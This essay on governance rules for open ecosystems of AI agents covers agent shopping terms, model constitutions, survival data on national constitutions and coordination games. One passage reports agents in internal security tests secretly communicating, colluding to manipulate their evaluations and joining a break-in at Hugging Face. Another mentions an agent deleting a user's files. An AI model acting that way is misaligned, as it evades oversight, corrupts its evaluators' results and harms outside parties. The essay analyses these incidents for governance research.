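# Durable interaction rules for open ecosystems of autonomous AI agents

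## Open agent ecosystems and the rules that govern them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act for someone. It browses websites, fills in forms, sends messages and spends money, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Companies that deal with agents have begun to write their own definitions. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) cover any software that "takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action on behalf of" a person or entity, which is broad enough to include a simple script. The agents most people encounter in late 2026 are personal assistants. OpenAI sells one called Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival product, Muse, books, buys and negotiates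 for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026).

Dots and Muse visit the same shops, airlines and booking sites, and so do agents from smaller firms and hobbyists. This is an open agent ecosystem, in which agents belong to many owners, anyone can send in a new one, and nobody designed the population as a whole. A company that runs a hundred of its own agents on its own servers has a closed system, and can rewrite or switch off any of them. Openness comes in degrees. Amazon can exclude agents from its store, but no single owner controls the wider web of shops, payment networks and agents around it. Interaction rules set out how agents in open ecosystems may identify themselves, communicate and trade, and what sanctions follow if they misbehave.

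An agent is hard to sanction because it has no money of its own to pay a fine, and its owner can copy, replace or rename it in seconds. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore argues that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. The person or organisation accountable for an agent is its operator. It isn't always obvious who operates a personal assistant when, for example, OpenAI runs the software and the customer gives the orders. Amazon's rules avoid this problem by binding everyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" on its services.

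Nobody has a census of agents, but a few company figures give the order of magnitude. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the product's first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), published in October. Accounts overstate use, since The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal Meta data, reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week some weeks after the September launch. OpenAI has a larger potential audience. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), dated 13 November, reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT. Few of them can have had a Dot then, because a personal account generally needed the Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, as Keverenge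 reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). American subscribers on either plan can now let a Dot buy things.

### One purchase and the rules it meets

Suppose one of those American subscribers asks a Dot for hiking boots. The Dot opens a shop's website, and the shop's computers have to work out what kind of visitor has arrived. The purchase now depends on an interoperability protocol, a technical convention that lets programs from different makers deal with one another. OpenAI wants shops to recognise one called Web Bot Auth, as Pogorelec explained in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The bot's owner attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the shop verifies it. The shop can tell from a valid signature whose bot is calling, but not what the bot will do next. MCP, which connects agents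 to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, are better-known protocols in the same layer.

Under a separate convention for payment, the user reviews the boots, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan or fingerprint. According to Pogorelec, the payment network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) then generates a stand-in card number, called a token, with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token through its ordinary checkout, and the network passes the charge to the user's real card. Neither the Dot nor the shop has access to the real card number.

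Even if all of this works, the Dot may have no right to be on the site. The next layer is the marketplace's terms, the contract that every visitor accepts by using the site. At Amazon, an agent must put its name in every web request, in the form "Agent/[agent name]". It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing or solve the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It must also stay off the site if Amazon has asked it to. eBay went further than Amazon. Its user agreement already barred robots and "other automated means" without permission, and the version in force since February 2026 names buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. The restaurant-booking service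 Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of customers who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

The remaining layer is the platform's governance, which determines who may write, change and enforce the terms and who hears complaints. Amazon keeps nearly all of these powers for itself. It may limit any agent's access "at our sole discretion", including by technical means, and may change the conditions at any time. A customer with a complaint can go to court in King County, Washington. The conditions give agent operators no part in drafting or approving anything. Amazon moved to block Meta's agent, Muse, almost as soon as it began shopping there. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), Steele describes this case and a new United Airlines policy that restricts agents even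 when they come through travel agencies.

Törnberg applies to agents the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rules. Operational rules, such as Amazon's requirement that an agent state its name, govern everyday dealings. Collective-choice rules settle how people make and change the operational ones, and constitutional rules settle who holds that authority. For most purposes, the last two can be grouped together as higher rules on who may make, change and enforce the others. Amazon's higher rules consist mostly of a single sentence reserving the right to make changes.

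Besides written rules, bots also have to get past shops' fraud filters. Many shops spent years tuning these filters to stop automated checkout, and the filters can't easily tell a welcome bot from an unwelcome one. Pogorelec notes that risk-scoring software may still refuse a purchase that the user, the card network and the shop's own terms all permit. OpenAI is working with fraud-detection firms and payment providers on this problem, and has published a playbook for merchants. Until shops act on it, their filters will restrict agents in some ways that nobody intended.

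### What people mean by a "constitution"

The word "constitution" is common in writing about rules for AI, but writers often use it to mean different things.

A constitution, in the ordinary sense, is the founding law of a state. It creates offices, sets the rules for who may hold them, and usually includes a procedure for amending it.

Among AI developers, "constitution" has come to mean a document about one model. Anthropic trains its models on a text called Claude's Constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants. OpenAI's Model Spec, another model constitution, serves a similar purpose. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) distinguishes model constitutions from a political community's founding document, and points out that a small number of employees draft them in private and that no third party enforces them. He thinks the word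 implies an authority that developers do not clearly hold and that the public never gave them. He also notes that the models do not fully follow the documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its models fall short of the Model Spec in some cases, and Anthropic commits to reporting divergences when it releases a model.

A prompt constitution is a list of written principles that someone places in an agent's context, the text the model reads before it acts. An operator can replace it in a minute, whereas a developer has to retrain the model to instil new values.

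A constitution can also govern a whole ecosystem. Törnberg runs a small working example called MoltJournal, a scientific journal written and reviewed by autonomous research agents. Its rules are in a versioned, machine-readable file that he calls a constitution, and a public log records activities and decisions. Responsibility rests with long-lived operators, however often they change the underlying models. Operators also have a duty to review other agents' papers, which earns them the credits they spend to submit their own. Unlike a model constitution, which applies to a model wherever it is used, MoltJournal's applies to any agent that takes part in the journal.

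Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, extends the word "constitution" even further, to the architecture itself, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and revises the terms of access, leaving users with "no exit and no voice". The claim about voice is easier to accept than the claim about exit, since a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can open a Muse account the same day. But as Stanger also says, the user can't take along the months of accumulated history that made the old assistant useful. She is still right that technical arrangements allocate power whether or not anybody has written a document about it, so a search for the constitutional rules of an agent ecosystem has to look beyond the files with "constitution" in the title.

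### Lasting, obeyed, and good

Endurance is how long a set of rules stays in force before someone replaces or suspends it. Compliance is how closely conduct matches the rules during that time. People confuse the two, and they take either as proof that the rules do some good. The fugitive slave clause of the United States Constitution, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, shows that a rule can last even though it does harm and many people defy it. It stood from 1789 until the Thirteenth Amendment made it void in 1865, although several northern states passed laws to obstruct it. Greater compliance would have made the clause more harmful, because more people would have been returned to slavery.

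Amazon's agent clause has a much shorter history, but here too the rule's survival doesn't show that agents obey it. The clause was in the conditions of 30 May 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found the same wording in August 2026 (*Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*), after Amazon had revised the document that May. The clause has therefore lasted at least fourteen months. Compliance is hard to measure because agents that type like humans do so to avoid detection. The incentive to comply is also weak, since an agent that identifies itself truthfully is easy for Amazon to block. Törnberg cites an old finding from the sociology of organisations that formal structures can diverge from actual practice, and there is no obvious reason why agents should be an exception.

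Even if every agent complied, Amazon's discretion might protect customers from careless software or protect Amazon from competitors, and the compliance rate would be the same either way. Törnberg makes a similar point about the experiments he would like to see, which can measure whether agents keep to the objectives people have set but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

Durability can even be a defect. "Architecture long outlives intentions," Stanger warns, and one design she favours is a small AI system that serves a single community, such as a county historical society, under a charter that might run for three years and lapses unless the society's board votes to renew it. An institution can also last without protecting the rules it oversees. Stanger describes Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its content decisions and which eventually received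 more than $200 million. The board still existed in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it.

### Two questions

The record of open agent ecosystems is short and unsettled, so it offers little evidence about what makes their rules last. By March 2026 OpenAI had pulled back from its first attempt at checkout inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). By November it had launched the wallet. Even the rule that a human approves every purchase looks temporary, since OpenAI expects users eventually to approve whole classes of purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or period. Older rule systems offer more evidence. National constitutions are the best documented, with known dates of adoption and replacement, and many lasted less than a generation.

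The other question is whether such rules add to individual alignment or can replace it. A model is individually aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Individual alignment can fail even when no other agents are involved. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email. Törnberg argues that aligning each model would not be enough, because the behaviour of a population depends on the rules under which its members interact. In his main example, from July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a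 company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

The incident doesn't prove that populations of agents need their own rules. A developer could reply that a well-aligned model would have refused to join a break-in however many others were doing it, and that this was therefore a failure of individual alignment repeated 700 times. It also happened in a closed system, where one company ran every agent and could in principle have retrained them all. In an open ecosystem, nobody can retrain every agent or require every operator to use a well-aligned model, so the rules have to cope with agents of unknown quality, including some built to cheat.

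It is therefore important to know whether rules can restrain agents inclined to break them, or only coordinate agents already inclined to comply. Törnberg, whose paper sets out principles but reports no results, proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules while holding the models, tasks and resources roughly constant. That would show what effect the rules have. Testing whether rules can replace alignment would also require varying the models and putting badly aligned agents under good rules.

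## How long national constitutions last and what the survival data show

Most of the evidence on why some national constitutions last longer than others comes from one research project. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to record the start and end of every written constitution in every independent state since 1789, then looked for features associated with longer survival. They expanded the paper into a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Other researchers and two of the three scholars themselves have since disputed parts of it.

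### Counting births and deaths

Elkins and colleagues counted a document as a constitution if it was titled "constitution", "fundamental law" or "basic law", if its provisions made it the highest law, or if it set up or suspended an executive or a legislature. They excluded the United Kingdom and found 792 constitutional systems through 2006. New documents had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force.

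In the survival data, a constitution's life ends when it is replaced or suspended, not when it is amended. A change counts as an amendment if it follows the existing constitution's amending rules, and as a replacement if it doesn't. The United States Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its drafters ignored the amending procedure in the Articles. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, but such cases are unusual. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98, while replacements correlate with their predecessors at only 0.53.

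The definition still matters when applying the findings to other rule systems. Amazon, for example, could rewrite every rule it has for agents under its power to change its own conditions, and by this definition it would only have amended them.

Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, can include constitutions that are still in force. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 had lasted 57 years when the census ended, and its final lifespan was unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out would discard many of the longest-lasting constitutions, and treating 57 years as the full lifespan would understate it. A survival model uses only the fact that the Basic Law lasted at least 57 years.

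The model estimates a hazard rate, the chance that a constitution ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. It is a Weibull model, in which the share of constitutions still in force at age t is S(t) = exp(−(λt)^p). λ sets the general level of risk, and p sets how the risk changes with age. If p equals 1, the hazard is constant, and if p is below 1, it falls as constitutions get older. The study concluded that a falling hazard was the prevailing pattern. Each characteristic of a constitution or a country multiplies the hazard by a ratio, so a ratio of 2 means twice the risk and 0.5 means half.

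For each country and year, the data include shocks such as coups, defeats in war, gains and losses of territory, and new constitutions in neighbouring states. They also include features of the constitution's design. Two of these are yes-or-no variables: public ratification, which means a referendum or an elected convention, and court review, which means that a court may judge whether laws are constitutional. The constitution's word count is a proxy for its specificity.

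Ease of amendment was harder to measure. Constitutions combine supermajorities, referendums and repeated votes in so many ways that nobody can rank the combinations by inspection. Counting actual amendments wouldn't work either, because the political pressures that produce amendments also produce replacements. A preliminary regression therefore estimated how much each procedural requirement raises or lowers the yearly chance of an amendment. These estimates gave a predicted amendment rate for an otherwise average country under each procedure.

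### How long they last

The mean lifespan in the paper is 17 years. Half of all constitutions have ended by age 18, and 19% are still in force at 50. About 7% last less than two years. It is odd that the mean is below the median, since the constitutions that last past 50 should pull the mean up, so the survival curve is a safer guide than the average.

The mean lifespan of a constitution varies by region, from 10.2 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America to 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. Lifespans have also shortened over time. The average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since, and the decline remains after controlling for the other variables in the model. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as happened in 1974 when Sweden replaced one that had lasted 165 years.

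The average risk that a constitution will end is lower between ages 18 and 50 than in its first 18 years. Half of constitutions end within 18 years, which implies an average hazard of about 3.9% a year. If that rate continued, about 15% would be left at age 50. Since 19% are left, the average hazard between 18 and 50 is about 3.0% a year.

The decline is uneven. The paper's more detailed estimate shows risk peaking around age 10 and again around 35, and constitutions don't seem to settle until they are nearly 50. A Weibull curve can't reproduce two peaks, but a Cox model, which assumes no particular curve, gave about the same results for the risk factors. The book's estimate has a single peak. Elkins's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's figures as roughly 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age 15, falling to 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These rates look too low for the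 book's median lifespan of 19 years, which requires an average of about 36 deaths per 1,000 a year. The exact age of greatest risk is too uncertain to plan around.

### What goes with a long life

The study's explanation begins with presidents and other executives who want more power than the constitution gives them. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments past their legislatures, and each oversaw a new constitution that extended the president's term. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia sought similar changes in the same period, but they obtained amendments, and their constitutions survived. Mexico's one-term limit has held since 1917. The study attributes this to the constitution's legitimacy, on the theory that widely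 accepted rules make it easier for people to act together against a violation.

If this account is right, constitutions that are easier to adapt should last longer, and the data support this. A constitution one standard deviation above the mean on the study's measure of ease of amendment had a 70% chance of lasting to age 50, compared with 13% for one a standard deviation below the mean.

If each group faced a constant hazard h, the share surviving 50 years would be exp(−50h). For the easily amended constitutions, h would be −ln(0.70)/50, or about 0.7% a year, and half would last at least 97 years. For the others, h would be −ln(0.13)/50, or about 4.1% a year, and half would last at least 17 years. Because the fitted hazard declines with age, the true risks would be above these averages in the early years and below them later.

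Constitutions with court review had a 43% lower risk of ending at any given time than those without it (hazard ratio 0.57). A court can reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions, which may make some amendments unnecessary.

Shocks mattered too. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end in a given year, defeat in war raised it by half, and each recent new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by about 12%. But more than half of constitutions survived even major crises, so the study argues that design deserves attention.

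The evidence on inclusion was weaker. In a complete autocracy, public ratification was associated with a 41% higher hazard. Each additional point on a 20-point democracy scale multiplied the hazard of publicly ratified constitutions by a further 0.91, so the two effects cancel at about 4 points. Above that, ratification is associated with a longer life. The authors explain this pattern by arguing that a dictator's referendum confers no real legitimacy. However, the 0.91 figure is statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level, and the authors filled gaps in their data with averages, which they warn can make marginal results look firmer than they are.

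They had no direct measure of who took part in drafting, so they used two substitutes, whether a foreign power had recently occupied the country and whether the country was democratising when the constitution appeared. Foreign occupation made no clear difference to how long constitutions lasted. Constitutions from democratising periods lasted slightly longer, but they consider this only marginal support for their hypothesis.

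They found that longer constitutions lasted slightly longer. They had expected the opposite, because detailed commitments are more likely to obstruct an executive. The hazard ratio of 0.26 compares the longest constitution with the shortest. If that scale ran from the 165 words of Bhutan's 1907 document to the 115,325 of India's, an extra 10,000 words (about the length of the United States Constitution) would reduce the hazard by only around 11%.

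### What changed in the book

The book enlarged the census to 935 constitutions and raised the estimated typical lifespan from 17 years to 19. The new figure is a median, so half of constitutions last longer. The book's *Conclusion* calls Thomas Jefferson "uncannily prescient" for proposing the same number in 1789. He wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, by which time, he calculated, most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead.

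Haiti and the Dominican Republic have produced about 7% of the world's constitutions, and Nardi's *Book Review* (2009) suggests that they lower the average lifespan. This would be a serious problem for a mean, but it affects a median less. Even if all of those constitutions had lasted less than 19 years, removing them would raise the median by only two or three years.

The book makes a firmer claim about inclusion than the paper does, estimating a life expectancy of 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 years for the most inclusive.

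The book's view of specificity changed more. Specificity was a surprise in the 2007 results, but in the book it is one of three design features, along with inclusion and flexibility, expected to prolong a constitution's life. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman 2014) sets out the book's reasons. Drafters who go into detail have to deal with likely disputes in advance instead of discovering them later. Detailed drafting also takes a lot of work, so the parties are reluctant to throw the result away, and a text that covers many subjects gives more groups a reason to keep it up to date. Detail also makes it clearer to everyone what counts as a violation.

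By these criteria the United States Constitution should not have lasted this long, because a small elite drafted it, its text is short and general, and amending it takes two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book, compares it with Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who still smoked at 117 and lived to 122. The model predicts only average risks, so one long-lived constitution doesn't refute it, just as one long-lived smoker doesn't refute the statistics on smoking.

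The theory also provides a partial explanation. As Nardi points out, the Supreme Court has read the word "commerce" broadly enough to support federal laws on civil rights and pollution. The Constitution is therefore more flexible in practice than its amendment clause suggests, and a study of constitutional texts alone can miss much of that flexibility.

### Amendment rules or amendment culture

The argument for flexibility assumes that easier procedures lead to more amendments. Ginsburg and Melton, who helped write the book, came to doubt this. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they found that a country's formal amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Some procedural hurdles, such as higher voting thresholds, were even associated with more amendments.

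No worldwide survey of attitudes toward constitutional amendment exists, so Ginsburg and Melton used the amendment rate of each country's previous constitution instead. This measure can produce strange results. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes American amendment culture on this measure as "fossilized", because it counts only the Articles of Confederation, which nobody ever amended, and ignores the two centuries since.

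Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that culture matters but deny that a single number can measure it. They give the example of Greece, where two successive parliaments must act on an amendment, with a general election in between. Ginsburg and Melton had suggested that public opinion might change during the delay. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, however, Greek elections are hardly ever about the constitution, and the main obstacle is distrust between the parties. The same procedure could work differently in a country where parties routinely compromise.

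The political scientist George Tsebelis, who defends the importance of written rules, objects on statistical grounds to using the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution as a measure of its culture. Countries often carry their amendment rules over from one constitution to the next, and in the democracies he examined, most replacements left amendment about as difficult as before. A high amendment rate under the old constitution may therefore reflect the same easy procedure that the new one has, and including the old rate in a regression will make the rule's effect look like an effect of culture. Tsebelis checked this with artificial data in which three procedural rules had real effects. Once the regression included the earlier amendment rate, most of those effects disappeared or came out with the wrong sign.

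His objection is a good reason not to conclude from the 2015 paper that rules are irrelevant. But it can't show how much they matter, because culture could also persist from one constitution to the next. The dispute is also about how often countries amend their constitutions, which is only one step in the argument about how long constitutions last.

### Combinations of conditions in Latin America

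The survival model estimates the average effect of each feature separately. *A Constitution I Am Used To?* (2025) instead examines which combinations of conditions are associated with survival in 17 Latin American countries after their transitions to democracy. It uses qualitative comparative analysis and codes each condition as present or absent. For example, a constitution counted as "amendable" if judges had substantial power to reinterpret it and changing it required approval from no more than 60% of the legislature.

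The study found four routes to endurance. The first combined an amendable constitution with many rights, and only this route explains Nicaragua and Peru. The most common route, which covers about 70% of the surviving cases, combined many rights with a history of few constitutional replacements. A third combined many rights and democratic origins with little sustained protest. The fourth fits only Chile, which kept its dictatorship-era constitution after voters rejected two proposed replacements.

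Easy amendment thus helped only when combined with other conditions. A long list of rights was nearly necessary, with Chile as the exception. This gives some support to the book's view of specificity, since a constitution with more rights covers more subjects. The results on replacement are also consistent with the case for flexibility, because every combination of conditions that led to a new constitution lacked easy amendment.

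Seventeen countries are too few to settle much, however. The six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, and only 14 occurred. The cut-off for "many rights", 48, was also chosen with the Venezuelan and Chilean cases in mind. A cut-off of 46 gave similar results, but the finding still depends heavily on a handful of countries.

### Obedience and the value of a long life

These survival figures don't measure whether governments obeyed their constitutions. Mexico's 1917 constitution appears in the data as a success from the start, although political practice didn't begin to match the text until the 1940s and there was no real electoral competition until the 1990s.

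*Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*, by Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak, uses a database of constitutional compliance that covers 175 countries since 1900. Earlier work had found that countries that respect their constitutions more tend to have higher income per person. The new study compares countries with similar histories of compliance and reports lasting economic benefits from obeying a constitution, which is different from keeping the same one for a long time.

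Elkins and colleagues think that long life is usually good for a democracy. Parties, central banks and other institutions need time to develop around a set of rules, and citizens need time to learn what the rules require. Frequent rewriting also gives whoever is in power repeated chances to change the rules in their own favor. They report that foreign direct investment averaged $1.54 billion a year under constitutions older than 17 years and $0.38 billion under younger ones. They rightly don't claim that age caused the difference, since stable and prosperous countries would attract investors and keep their constitutions anyway.

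Long-lived constitutions also have drawbacks. Jefferson complained that a lasting constitution lets the dead govern the living. People who never have to write a new one also lose an occasion to think about how they want to be governed. The book reports some evidence that replacing constitutions periodically has benefits. *How Constitutions Die* (Albert, 2025) contrasts countries where a violent crisis brings down the constitution with countries where political leaders replace it lawfully. Neither happens in the United States, and Albert asks whether a constitution that never ends is good or bad for the country.

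Flexibility also has a drawback, because a constitution can last while losing some of its protections. The Latin American presidents who amended away their term limits kept their constitutions in force by removing a restraint on themselves.

### How much the design findings can bear

Nobody can assign constitutions to countries at random, so all this evidence is observational. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, argue that many studies in the field inspire only limited confidence in their causal claims. One problem is omitted variables, such as a dominant elite that might choose a particular design and also cause instability for reasons unrelated to that design. Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, add geography, diversity and historical legacies to the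 survival model, all of which could influence both a country's choice of design and its later stability. Causation can also run backwards, because politicians who expect a settled future may be more willing to agree on a workable amendment procedure.

In *Measurement and Causal Identification*, Chilton and Versteeg reply that researchers already know about these problems and have been working on them. That is a fair defence of the field, but it doesn't make the 2007 estimates causal.

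The evidence is strongest for flexibility. Its estimated effect is very large, the histories of Vargas and Chávez show how it could work, and the Latin American study found an effect in the same direction. But part of the effect comes from the definitions. A constitution survives a sweeping change made through an easy amendment procedure, whereas the same change made outside a hard procedure counts as a death. The measure of ease is also an estimate drawn from amendment records, and the margins of error don't account for that. It is reasonable to believe that a workable way of changing rules makes people less likely to discard them, but not that it cuts a constitution's yearly risk of death from 4.1% to 0.7%.

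The evidence that inclusion causes constitutions to last longer is weaker. The ratification result is statistically fragile, and the measures of participation in drafting are indirect. Democracies that hold genuine referendums probably differ from other countries in many ways that also help constitutions last.

Comparing constitutions within one place removes some of those differences, and Friedman does this for New Hampshire. The state's 1776 constitution, which an assembly adopted without a popular vote, lasted eight years. Its successor is still in force. Two-thirds of the voters accepted it after years of conventions and rejected drafts. But the drafters of 1776 wanted only a stopgap for the war with Britain, and their text had no amendment procedure, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of inclusion either.

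The evidence on specificity is the weakest. The authors predicted the opposite result, found a small effect, and explained it afterwards. The book's larger census contains mostly the same constitutions, so it isn't an independent test. Length is also a poor measure of detail, since a long text may cover many subjects briefly or a few exhaustively. A constitution that survives also has more time to grow. The count of 115,325 words for India, for example, includes amendments up to 2002, more than half a century after the original text.

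## Why rules can hold without an outside enforcer, and what changes with software agents

The survival data show which constitutions tend to last, but not why a president who commands an army would obey one. The traditional view of a constitution as a contract between the people and their rulers doesn't explain this, because contracts work when a court can enforce them, and nobody has that power over a whole state. In *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design*, Klochko and Ordeshook argue that the search for an enforcer is circular. If judges enforce the constitution, somebody has to keep the judges within their powers. If the legislature does that, something has to restrain the legislature, and the only candidate is the constitution again.

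In 1989, the political theorist Russell Hardin proposed seeing a constitution as a means of coordinating people. In a passage that Klochko and Ordeshook quote, he wrote that it "does not depend for its enforcement on external sanctions". Drivers similarly keep to one side of the road because each expects the others to, and would be foolish not to. Ordeshook adopted the idea in *Constitutional Stability* (1992) because it better explained how a constitution could enforce itself. Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), applied it to the rights that citizens must coordinate to protect. He argued that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on their power.

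On this view, the content of a rule often matters less than whether everyone follows the same one. Klochko and Ordeshook doubt that it makes much difference whether the House of Representatives has 435 members or 345. Leaving the number open would have been far more dangerous, because politicians would have fought over it whenever it affected the result.

### Two parties and a breach

Suppose a company running an online marketplace breaks its own terms by withholding money it owes two sellers, A and B. Each seller can challenge the breach by withdrawing its goods, or stay silent. If both challenge, the company backs down and each seller gains 2. If only one does, the company keeps withholding the money and the challenger loses 1 in missed sales. A silent seller gets 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

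| | B challenges | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither party would gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. If both sellers challenge the breach, a seller who switched to silence would get 0 instead of 2. If both stay silent, a seller who switched to a challenge would get −1 instead of 0. The same two sellers, with the same interests, may therefore either enforce the rule or tolerate the breach.

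Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will challenge with probability p, a challenge is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, to A on average. Silence is worth 0, so A gains on average from challenging only if p is above 1/3. More generally, if a joint challenge gains b and a lone one loses c, the threshold is c/(b + c). Reducing the loss from a lone challenge therefore makes the rule easier to defend.

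A written rule can raise p. Suppose that without one, B would recognise the withheld money as a breach only half the time, and would challenge 60% of the breaches it recognised. Then p is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and A stays silent. If a published clause sets a payment deadline, B might recognise the breach 90% of the time. Then p rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and A challenges. B reasons about A in the same way, so the 60% should rise too.

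For this to work, the rule has to be common knowledge, which means that both sellers know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A clause that both have read would have much less effect if neither knew whether the other had read it. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people converge on because it stands out to all of them. Myerson uses this idea in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* to explain the foundations of political institutions.

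A seller needs more confidence that each of the others will join when a challenge requires a larger group. If a challenge worked only when all five sellers in a market joined, and each of the other four joined independently with probability q, A would need q⁴ to exceed 1/3, which means q must be above about 0.76.

If the company foresees a joint challenge, it pays on time and nobody has to challenge it, so the rule is self-enforcing. Elkins and colleagues describe the enforcers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each party does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so a clearer rule wouldn't help. They also argue that a constitution gives people a shared definition of a violation, which fits the game above better.

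### Which rules coordinate people well

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller and can punish it only by refusing to buy for a period. Only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter cheating. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither can observe the other's standard, so they need an institution that publicly classifies the seller's conduct as acceptable or not.

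Buyers lose something by boycotting, so each will join only if the classifications protect its own interests often enough. If either buyer drops out, deterrence fails. The rules therefore can't neglect the interests of anyone needed to enforce them, which is a better argument for inclusion than the survival data could provide. But the argument applies only to those participants, so a buyer whose boycott made no difference would have no such protection.

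The classifications also have to be clear, and stable enough that taking part in a boycott today brings protection later. Someone needs the authority to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker had in medieval Iceland.

Klochko and Ordeshook conclude that constitutions should be short and simple. They argue that giving up a bus seat to an old woman could not work as a custom if the rule specified ages, a medical examination and the weight of her groceries. They also recommend drafting in private, because open drafting brings out conflicts, and then involving as many people as possible in ratification, because this makes the agreement common knowledge.

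Their advice on length conflicts somewhat with the weak finding that longer constitutions lasted slightly longer. They also accept that a text can contain too little. They think the most evident failure of the United States Constitution was that it did not address secession, for which Americans had no shared custom to fall back on. How much to write down seems to depend on what people already expect of one another.

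Unclear rules can do damage even when nobody breaks them. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, considers lawful acts that many people suspect are unlawful. Some citizens resist and others go along, and each side starts to wonder whether the other cares about the rules. In the sellers' game, p has then already fallen by the time of the next suspected breach, which may be real.

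Laboratory evidence gives the theory mixed support. In *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?*, Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020) gave players random ranks and paired them to settle who would claim a prize and who would concede it. Following the ranks avoided conflict but favoured high-ranked players. In some sessions, enough disobedience reset the ranks, and high-ranked players could share their winnings to prevent this. On average the threat didn't make them share more, and overthrows were frequent and costly. Some groups became stable, but only after an overthrow happened to put generous players on top. People in power may therefore not respond even to a credible threat of resistance.

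Chatziathanasiou and colleagues also cite experiments in which focal points were much less effective at helping players coordinate once their payoffs were even slightly unequal. The sellers in the example have identical payoffs, which makes their problem easier than most real ones. Experiments by the economists Cason and Mui are more encouraging for markets whose members are companies. When leaders tried to divide and exploit their subordinates, groups resisted as often as individuals did. Letting the players communicate helped deter the leaders.

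### Shared resources and the temptation to shirk

Some rules have to solve a harder problem than coordination. Under the Articles of Confederation, every American state benefited if Congress had money, but each preferred that the others raise it. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress could neither make the states pay nor punish those that didn't. This was a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing exactly what each state owed did not solve it.

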